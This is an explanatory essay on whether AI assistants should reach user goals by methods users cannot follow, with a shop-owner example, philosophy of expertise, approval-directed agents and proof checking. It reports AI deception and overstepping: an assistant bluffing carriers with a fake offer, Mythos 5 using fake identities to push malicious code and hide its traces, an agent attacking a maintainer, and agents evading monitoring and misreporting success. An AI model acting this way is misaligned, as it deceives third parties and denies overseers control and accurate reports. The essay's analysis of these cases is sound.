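# Should AI assistants pursue a user's goals by methods the user cannot follow?

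## What it means to follow an assistant's methods

An AI assistant is an AI system that acts for a user. Early assistants set timers and answered questions, but assistants in 2026 accept a goal in ordinary language and work out how to reach it. They then search the web, write to people, run programs and spend money, often while the user does something else. An assistant's methods are the steps, tools, reasoning and dealings with other people by which it reaches the goal. The user knows the goal because she set it, but she may know almost nothing about the methods. People who build and study assistants disagree about when that is acceptable.

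*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study, defines an assistant by its function, meaning what its designers intend it to do, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, "in line with the user's expectations". On this definition, the user's expectations bind the assistant as well as her instructions do, so it should avoid strategies she would think improbable, or check with her before trying one. Defining an assistant by its function also allows for two kinds of fault. It malfunctions if it fails to do its job, and it functions improperly if it does its job by a mechanism nobody intended. The second fault is harder to notice because the user gets what she asked for.

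### From goal to report

A delegated task starts with a goal, moves to a plan and then to actions, and ends with a report. The same study illustrates the early stages with a restaurant booking. The user asks for a table in the evening. The assistant asks her about cuisine, place and time, and checks her calendar for clashes. It searches the web, offers her some options, then fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. In this example, the user sees nearly everything that matters to her.

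Users see less of an assistant's methods as tasks get longer. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that organises a birthday party and pays for the venue from the user's bank account, without the user specifying each action in advance. The paper also notes that this makes assistants useful, because people can get more done, including things beyond their own skill or knowledge. Delegating a goal therefore involves leaving some of the methods to the assistant. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which draws on the law that governs human agents, gives a starker example, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and asks it to turn that into $1 million within months through an online retail platform. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what kinds of transaction to make, which customers to target or how to market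 to them, so the agent has to use discretion, as a human agent would.

Ordinary consumers can now delegate on something like these terms. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, "always-on agents built to handle everything" (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*), and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it into. Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal and sets boundaries, and it works in the background and gets in touch when it needs attention (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one everyday case from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked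 to look, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Users can decide how often ChatGPT, the product that contains Dots, must ask before it acts in a connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with intermediate options that let ChatGPT read, or take low-risk actions, without asking. Actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase can require more review. When ChatGPT does ask, it may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. A user who reads the card learns what ChatGPT is about to do, but not necessarily what led up to it.

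### A shop owner's delivery costs

Suppose a woman runs a shop that delivers some orders in its own van and sends the rest through parcel carriers. She asks her assistant to cut delivery costs by 15 per cent. By the next morning the assistant has (a) computed new van routes with an optimisation she cannot trace, (b) told the carriers about a rival offer that does not exist, and (c) replaced the spreadsheet she used to plan deliveries with code she cannot maintain. Costs fall by 15 per cent, with nine points coming from the routes and six from the carriers' lower prices.

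The routes may contain a mistake she cannot spot, such as failing to account for a street that closes on market days. If the routes are good, though, it is hard to say what she has lost by not knowing how the program found them.

The worry about the invented offer is consent. The bluff worked, but it made her party to a lie she did not authorise and might well have forbidden, told on her behalf to firms she must deal with again next year. The carriers also have a grievance. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a legal treatise on which an agent must act honestly towards third parties as well as towards the principal, the person who gives the instructions, so a human agent could not excuse the lie by pointing to the goal. The carriers may not know that software wrote to them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented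 practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Even if the code runs perfectly, there is a worry that the user will become dependent on the assistant. When a carrier changed its fuel surcharge, she used to update one cell in a spreadsheet. Now she has to ask the assistant or pay a programmer, and if she cancels her subscription, she will have a tool she can't fix herself.

### Why a user may not follow the means

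She did not follow that part of the work because the assistant never mentioned the lie, which she would have understood at once, so the remedy is disclosure. American law already has a similar rule for human agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential statement of that law, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties or that the principal would wish to have. For an assistant's methods, a material fact is one that could change a reasonable user's decision to go ahead, and the fictitious offer surely qualifies. The rule is harder to apply to software because it covers what an agent knows or should know. *Governing AI Agents* treats it as an open scientific question how to find out what an AI agent "knows" and whether it communicates that accurately. It also notes that AI agents can already withhold information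 strategically, so an omission from the report may be deliberate.

A user may also be unable to follow an assistant's methods because it takes too many steps too quickly. Suppose the night's work consisted of two thousand map queries, price comparisons, drafts and test runs. Each might be simple, but the shop owner still could not read them all before opening time. Full disclosure would give her even more to read, and if she had to read every step, she might as well have done the job herself. Employers have long faced a milder form of this problem, since watching an employee directly is expensive, and becomes more so as the work grows more complex and the employee gets more discretion. It helps to oversee the work selectively, through a summary that puts the material facts first, a few points at which the assistant must stop and ask, an automatic monitor that looks for particular kinds of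 step, or limits agreed beforehand on what the assistant may do, spend and access.

The replacement code is open to her inspection and may be only two hundred lines long, but she cannot read it because she never learned to program. She needs an explanation in terms she knows, some training, or a programmer who can check it for her. The same code may be legible to her nephew, so it makes little sense to call code or a plan legible without saying to whom. A method is legible when its intended user can understand and check it in the time available.

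Sometimes nobody can explain why a method produced a particular result. An engineer may understand the general principle of a route optimiser but be unable to explain, in terms a person could hold in mind, why one van should visit the north side of town first on Tuesdays. The problem can be worse when an assistant relies on a large neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An honest assistant and an educated user are not enough to solve it. The remaining options are to test the output, use the method only where errors do little harm, choose a method that people do understand, or wait for research to explain this one.

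*How the machine thinks*, an article on the opacity of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three of these obstacles: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity of machine learning algorithms themselves. Long delegated tasks add the problem of volume. A single task can involve several obstacles, so removing one may not help. If a company publishes its optimiser's code, for example, the method is no longer secret, but the shop owner still can't follow it.

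Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that how much a person needs to understand about a system depends on what that person is trying to do. Engineers need to know its inner causal workings so they can repair and improve it. Users need to know what it does and under what conditions it does it well. People who are affected by the system but don't use it need to know how different inputs would have changed the result. This last kind of knowledge doesn't require knowing how the system works internally. For example, someone can know that a program returns x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y. On this account, the shop owner doesn't need to know how the route optimiser works internally.

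That seems right about the routes, but it does not apply to the carriers. Zhou and Danks's running example is face recognition, and the arithmetic inside a face recogniser affects nobody until it produces an answer. An assistant's means include emails, purchases and promises, which have effects whether or not the goal is reached, so a user with no interest in engineering can still have a strong interest in them.

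### Plan, trace and report

When the user looks matters as well as what she looks at. She can read the assistant's plan before it acts, watch the trace (a running record of its steps) while it acts, and read its report afterwards.

Only the plan lets her object before anything has happened, but it is a forecast and often a vague one. "Renegotiate carrier rates" would have looked sensible to her, and the assistant may not have decided to bluff until a carrier refused its first request. The trace would contain the actual email, but she could stop it only if she were looking at the right minute. She gets the report after the emails have been sent, and the assistant itself writes it. She wants the report to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the assistant did and why. "Costs are down 15 per cent after route changes and new carrier terms" is true but leaves out the bluff, the one fact she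 would have cared about.

Products differ a good deal in which of these they offer. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, as of the end of 2025, ten provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of the tools they used. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. With two of the five browser agents, users could not easily step in between sending a request and the agent finishing. Three developer tools asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. A check limited to high-risk steps would probably miss an email with one false sentence. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the products,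 so the counts partly reflect how much each company chose to document.

Even a perfect trace of what a system did may not explain why it did it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to keep track of agents. It distinguishes visibility from explainability, which is the ability to understand why a system produced a particular output. A complete log of the route optimiser would show the shop owner which orders went in and which routes came out, but not why the van starts in the north.

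### Understanding a method and checking its result

The shop owner may not need to know how the assistant chose the new routes if she can check the result. A result is checkable if a person can test whether it is correct without understanding how it was produced. Mathematicians rely on this when a proof-checking program confirms a proof that an AI wrote. The shop owner can use a simpler test: add up the miles on the new routes, send the van out for a week, and compare the bills.

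She cannot confirm that her route is the cheapest, because a van with twenty stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, but she can confirm that it is cheaper than last month's. That is the test she needs, since she asked for a 15 per cent cut and not for the lowest possible cost. Her total bill might have fallen because she sold less, so she should compare the cost per delivery.

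But she cannot find the lie by checking the bills, however carefully she does it. They show six points of savings from the carriers, and they would show the same six if a real rival had made a real offer. The check also won't show her that she can no longer alter her own planning tool. Manzini and colleagues distinguish between reliance and trust. Relying on something means predicting, from its past performance, that it will do the job. Trust also involves expectations about values and commitments, and they argue that trust in an assistant needs evidence that it is aligned with the user's interests as well as evidence that it is competent. A year of accurate routes is good evidence that the assistant is competent at routes, but poor evidence about what it will say to a carrier who refuses a discount.

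Understanding a method also doesn't guarantee the result. If the assistant had proposed calling each carrier to ask for a lower price, she would have understood every step, but her costs might not have fallen.

### Three views of what the assistant owed her

If reliable results are enough, an assistant that dependably delivers what the shop owner asked for need not use methods she understands. If assistants should keep to methods the user can follow, it should give up some of the saving when the only way to get it involves steps she could not understand and check. If users should agree to limits and consequences, she should settle in advance what the assistant may do and which effects she will accept, and leave the individual steps to it.

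## The view that reliable results are enough

The case for this view starts from the fact that people already rely on methods they don't understand. The shop owner drives over bridges whose load calculations she has never seen and takes tablets whose chemistry she could not follow, and hardly anyone would call her careless. If she may rely on an engineer or a pharmacist, it isn't obvious why she may not rely on a route optimiser with a good record.

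Most of the argument comes from three philosophers. John Hardwig wrote about experts, Alex John London about medicine, and Juan Durán about computer simulation and later about machine learning in science. None of them was writing about an assistant that sends emails and spends money, so some of their arguments may not apply here.

### Relying on people who know

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked how a person can be rational in believing something without having the evidence for it. The argument goes roughly like this:

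1. An expert has carried out the inquiry that gives evidence for some claim.
2. A layman has not carried it out, may lack the talent to do so, and may not even understand the expert's evidence.
3. The layman does have good reasons to think that the expert has carried it out.
4. Good reasons of that kind are enough to make the layman's belief rational.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Hardwig defends it by pointing out that, without it, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. A layman who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors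 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer, for example if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument. Hardwig also holds that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for a bridge ends with an engineer, but the chain for the van routes may end with a program whose makers cannot explain why the van should start in the north.

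### When nobody can explain why it works

London discussed that kind of case in a 2019 argument about diagnostic software. People expect experts to explain their recommendations, and London thinks this is reasonable for structural engineers, who know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century, and lithium for mood disorders for half a century, without knowing how either drug worked. Some of the explanations they did have were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

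London concludes that, where causal knowledge is this incomplete, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. Choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to explain also harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Accuracy alone does not satisfy London, who also wants regulators to confine each system to the tasks on which someone has tested it, and developers to compare it with existing care before hospitals adopt it. To show why, London describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually send people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk. But a hospital that used the rating to decide who needed intensive care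 could turn away the patients it had been saving.

Durán offers a more general theory, called computational reliabilism. Durán's *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. By that standard, nearly every large computation is opaque to everyone. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán therefore looks for justification outside the algorithm. In this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time.

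A user cannot observe a tendency directly, so Durán relies on indicators. Some are technical, such as whether the algorithm has been validated against real data and how well similar methods have worked in the past. Others are the expertise and scientific knowledge used to build the algorithm, and whether other researchers have replicated and debated its results. A user can weigh all of these even if they cannot trace how the algorithm reached a particular output.

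Durán does not think high accuracy is enough either. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had picked up some pattern in the original photos. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that facial measurements do not capture. A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate diagnoses and treatments in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement.

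### From believing a result to letting an assistant act

These arguments apply well to the van routes, because a few months of cheaper deliveries in the shop owner's own town are the kind of local evidence Durán asks for.

These arguments carry over less well to an assistant that does many kinds of work. A diagnostic program may read the same type of scan thousands of times, so the regulators London describes can test how reliably it does so. A general assistant's work varies much more. Its maker may have tested it on thousands of negotiations with carriers, but the shop owner's negotiation could differ from those as much as a Danish hospital differs from an American one.

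It also matters whether a person decides what to do with an output before it takes effect. A radiologist can ignore a program's reading or order another scan, whereas an assistant with permission to act sends the email itself. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, draws a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that work autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

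Hardwig's exception for bad faith also matters here. Manzini and colleagues point out that assistants can depart from their users' goals, or even from their developers' intentions, and that developers have interests of their own. A user may be unable to judge any of this from experience. Manzini and colleagues compare her to a patient who knows nothing about a doctor's motives but trusts the hospital because of professional norms, certification and law. On that model, a user would need outside checks on the product and the company, as well as a run of satisfactory results, to justify relying on an assistant.

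### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties. A search for a proof sends no emails to carriers, and a proof is right or wrong however anyone found it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the largest trial so far, in which OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that people would probably find more errors.

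About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which people and programs can write proofs that a computer checks. None of the three withdrawn papers did, as noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules, so a sign error that invalidated a step would make the check fail. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by a language model, as "untrusted search".

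The case for relying on results is about as strong as it can be when a proof can be checked independently of the machine that wrote it. A mathematician can then accept the theorem even if nobody has followed the machine's reasoning. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, mathematicians could start by running a checker on it.

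The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would discover the mistake. A mistake that made a statement too weak would be harder to notice, because the kernel would accept the proof.

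Xena counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem.

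A Lean check also does not cover the accompanying written proof. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the code passes. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a mismatch of this kind between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The formal proof can be correct even if the written one is wrong, so a reader who wants to know why the theorem holds still has to check the written proof.

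The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, made with help from AI. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepted it. A week-old version of a separate checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Paulson (2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*) knew of no case of an independent checker catching such an error after a kernel had missed it. Lean has since added four more checkers, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). These bugs are a small risk compared with that of proving the wrong statement.

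Some practical work can be checked just as rigorously. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. The shop owner's planning tool could in principle come with a similar proof, but somebody would first have to write down exactly what the tool should do.

### What a good check is worth

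Most tasks have weaker checks than a proof does. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any study. Let p be the chance that a method succeeds, B the benefit if it does, d the chance that a check catches a failure, and L the loss from a failure that nobody catches. If checking is free and a caught failure costs nothing, then

Value = pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

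With B = 100 and L = 1,000, three cases come out as follows.

| Method | p | d | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, weak check | 0.95 | 0.2 | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Legible | 0.90 | 0.8 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Opaque, strong check | 0.95 | 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

The opaque method fails half as often as the legible one, but with a weak check the user misses four of its failures in every hundred tasks, against two with the legible method. Each missed failure costs ten times what a success brings in, so the legible method does better. The opaque method does better if its check catches more than half of its failures or, even with the weak check, if a missed failure costs less than 2.5 times what a success brings in. A user has little reason to care how an assistant made a list of restaurants, but more reason to care how it moves her savings.

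Someone who thinks results are enough can take this as advice to fund better checks before explanations. However, d is hard to measure. A developer can count the failures a check caught, but the ones it missed do not appear in the same records, so a weak check can easily look strong. Planting known errors and counting how many the check finds would give a better estimate, at least for errors that somebody thought to plant.

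### Harm that a good result can hide

The main objection is that checking the result can miss harm done in reaching it. The shop owner's bills, for example, did not show that her carriers had been lied to. The formula even counts the invented offer as a success, so d, which concerns only failures, does not apply.

To account for the lie, we can subtract hH from the formula, where h is the chance that a method does harm along the way, whether or not it succeeds, and H is the size of that harm. If the opaque method with the strong check has a 3 per cent chance of doing harm of size 1,000, its value falls from 90 to 60. That is below the value of the legible method, provided that a user who could follow the legible method would have stopped the harm in time. Better checking of the result can't make up the difference, since even a perfect check would add only 5.

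Defenders can reply that this objection defines the result too narrowly. The shop owner wanted honest dealing with her carriers as well as a 15 per cent saving. A developer could run the assistant through thousands of simulated negotiations and record how often it lies, much as a drug trial records side effects as well as cures. If it almost never lied, she could rely on its honesty without reading the emails, just as she relies on its routes.

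This is a good reply for harms that somebody has thought of. But the testers have to decide in advance what to count, and they can easily leave something out. To count lies, they also have to read what the assistant wrote to the carriers, so somebody is examining its methods. The shop owner can then depend on the testers as Hardwig's layman depends on an expert. She still doesn't need to follow the assistant's dealings herself, but the view now requires that someone be able to follow them.

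Another reply is to use opaque methods only where the result contains everything that matters. A route optimiser that receives addresses and returns a list of stops doesn't deal with carriers, so it can't deceive them. The shop owner could let it plan the van's day and handle the carriers herself. She would keep the nine points of savings from the routes, but would have to find out how much of the other six the carriers would give her if she asked.

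## The view that assistants should keep to methods the user can follow

On this view, the shop owner's assistant should have used only methods that she could understand and check, even if that meant saving her less than 15 per cent. People defend the view on grounds of safety, because a user who can follow a plan can reject it before it does harm. This argument should matter even to someone who doesn't value understanding for its own sake. People also defend the view on grounds of autonomy, because they need explanations to run their own lives, even if an assistant never does any harm.

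### What a stated goal leaves out

When people state a goal, they leave out most of what they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, illustrates this with an imaginary device called the outcome pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and can bring about anything that is physically possible and not too unlikely.

Suppose a man in a wheelchair tries to use the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets his request for distance even though he wanted her alive. If he rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. The pump has a regret button, and its makers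 designed it to avoid futures in which the user presses that button, but a burning beam crushes the man before he can reach it.

Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem, because he would have to think of every bad method in advance. It doesn't occur to him to forbid blowing up the building, because a human rescuer would never consider it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The shop owner likewise asked for lower delivery costs without mentioning honesty, because she took it for granted.

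Unlike an outcome pump, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and could explain what is wrong with the explosion. But Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 clarifying that his argument concerns how much a system's goals would have to include, not what an AI could understand or predict. An assistant may predict that the shop owner would dislike a lie and still lie for her, if only the saving determines what it does.

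### Choosing actions by how the user would rate them

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In Christiano's example, Arthur is the agent and Hugh is the overseer, the person whose judgement counts. Arthur chooses what to do in this way:

1. It considers each action open to it.
2. For each one, it estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
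3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating, then starts again.

Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so it doesn't have to ask him every time, but it can ask if it expects him to approve of asking.

Hugh can still judge an action by its consequences, but only those he can foresee. The outcome pump would choose the explosion because that moves the mother furthest. Arthur would expect Hugh to rate breaking the gas main near 0, and so would choose a different action. Hugh would not need to have thought of explosions beforehand.

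The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead rate a safe crossing 1, a fatal one 0, and the slightly slower detour 0.995 in either case, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now higher, so Arthur takes the detour.

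Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to be fairly harmless. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and Hugh soon notices. A system with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Christiano did not claim to know how to build a sophisticated approval-directed agent. A later training method, MONA, uses a similar idea.

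Hugh's rating of an action is only as reliable as his understanding of it, so this proposal gives a reason to prefer methods the user can follow. If Arthur suggests opening valve 7 and Hugh approves without knowing that it feeds the gas main, his approval does not make the action any safer.

### An attack on a stranger's software

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, used methods that the people who set its task would never have accepted. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. The model researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public,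 the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it did so because it was trying to complete its task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution, but the model misbehaved in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

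During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode without internet access to see how much that belief mattered. They restarted from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and added to its summary of its work up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let it continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every replay in which it continued the task. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

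Mythos 5 could identify what was wrong with the attack but attacked anyway, which is the gap that Yudkowsky's note describes. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it made many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated and no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers write such instructions too. The researchers take this pattern as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task distorts the conclusion. An assistant that has to predict its user's approval could make the same kind of error, predicting approval whenever that would let it finish.

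Anthropic's own replays suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. If that holds for other tasks, a user who wants to rule out a method should do so before the assistant starts using it.

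Some newer models attack much less often. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behave well because they recognise a test.

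The case is better evidence for requiring approval than for requiring methods the user can follow. Anyone can understand a fake account, so an assistant that used only methods its user could follow might have done the same thing. AISI's staff would surely have stopped the model if they had seen it create the account, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

### Explanations and control over one's own life

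The autonomy argument comes from philosophers who write about institutions that use algorithms to make decisions about people. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests and values within an institution. People need explanations partly to work out what to do next, and partly to hold someone to account for a mistaken or unfair decision.

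A bank's program might turn down a woman's loan application. If she learns that her existing debts made the difference, she can pay some off and apply again, or complain if she finds that the program counted a debt she had already repaid. A refusal without reasons doesn't help her do either.

Bram Vaassen reaches a similar conclusion in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* by considering causal explanation. A causal explanation identifies what an outcome depended on, and so what a person might change to get a different one. Opaque algorithms that make life-changing decisions, for example about jobs or bail, can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry, because a person can receive a correct decision and still not know how to get a better one next time.

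Much of the case for a right to explanation doesn't carry over from the loan applicant to the shop owner, because the applicant did not choose the bank's program and cannot overrule it. The shop owner chose her assistant, gave it its goal, and can stop using it at any time. She may also prefer not to know the details, and deciding what to leave to others is part of running her own life.

The argument does extend to her when her later choices depend on how the assistant got its result. Suppose she believes that the carriers lowered their prices because she sends them so many parcels. She may budget for the same prices next year, or mention the discount to another carrier. But the carriers lowered their prices because the assistant made up a rival offer, and she may find that out only when someone asks to see it. By contrast, she can plan her year without knowing why the van starts in the north.

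The argument also applies to the people an assistant deals with. If the shop owner has her assistant screen applicants for a driver's job, they are in much the same position as the woman at the bank. The shop owner can't explain a rejection to them unless she understands it herself, so she has a reason to follow the method even if she isn't curious about it.

Still, the autonomy argument doesn't justify limiting assistants to methods their users can follow. For most purposes, an assistant could respect a right to explanation by answering the user's questions truthfully. The argument counts against a method only when nobody can give a usable explanation and the outcome significantly affects someone's life.

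### Limits on what the assistant can do

If the AI, Arthur, acts only when an action looks good to both it and the human, Hugh, its decisions can be no better than those of the less able of the two. Christiano acknowledged this and asked why Hugh would not then do the work himself.

Part of the answer is that judging an idea is often easier than having it. The shop owner may never have thought of offering a discount to customers who choose the same delivery day as their neighbours, but she would quickly see why it saves fuel. An assistant could go through thousands of ideas and bring her the best few that she can follow. It would then be limited to ideas she could recognise as good after some thought, which are many more than she could come up with alone.

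Christiano also suggested making the overseer more capable as the agent improves, with AI systems helping people to judge the work of other AI systems. For instance, a second assistant could examine the replacement code and explain it to the shop owner in terms she knows, so that she could judge more of it herself. But if she has to take the second assistant's word, she no longer follows the method herself and is again in the same position as Hardwig's layman.

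Neither answer helps with methods that nobody can explain. In a later interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument from physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. Researchers have measured how much is lost by requiring legible plans in some settings, and the loss isn't always small. The chance that an unexplained method will go wrong is therefore not enough to justify forbidding all of them.

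### Approval won by persuasion

An assistant that needs approval may try to get it by deception or pressure. Mythos 5 created a second account to vouch for its own code. In another incident, which Anthropic recounts on its Alignment Science blog, a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success, each in about 2 per cent of them. In some of the severe cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

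In the two maintainer cases, the agent was pursuing some other goal and needed a person's approval to reach it. Christiano instead designed Arthur to choose actions by estimating how Hugh would rate each one on reflection, not by their effect on Hugh's later ratings. Hugh would presumably give a very low rating to any action that misled him. As long as Arthur follows this procedure, it has nothing to gain from persuasion.

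Hugh can also make honest mistakes, and a powerful search will tend to find them. Suppose the shop owner would wrongly approve only one bad plan in a thousand, and her assistant considers 2,000 bad plans. If her mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one bad plan looks good to her is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

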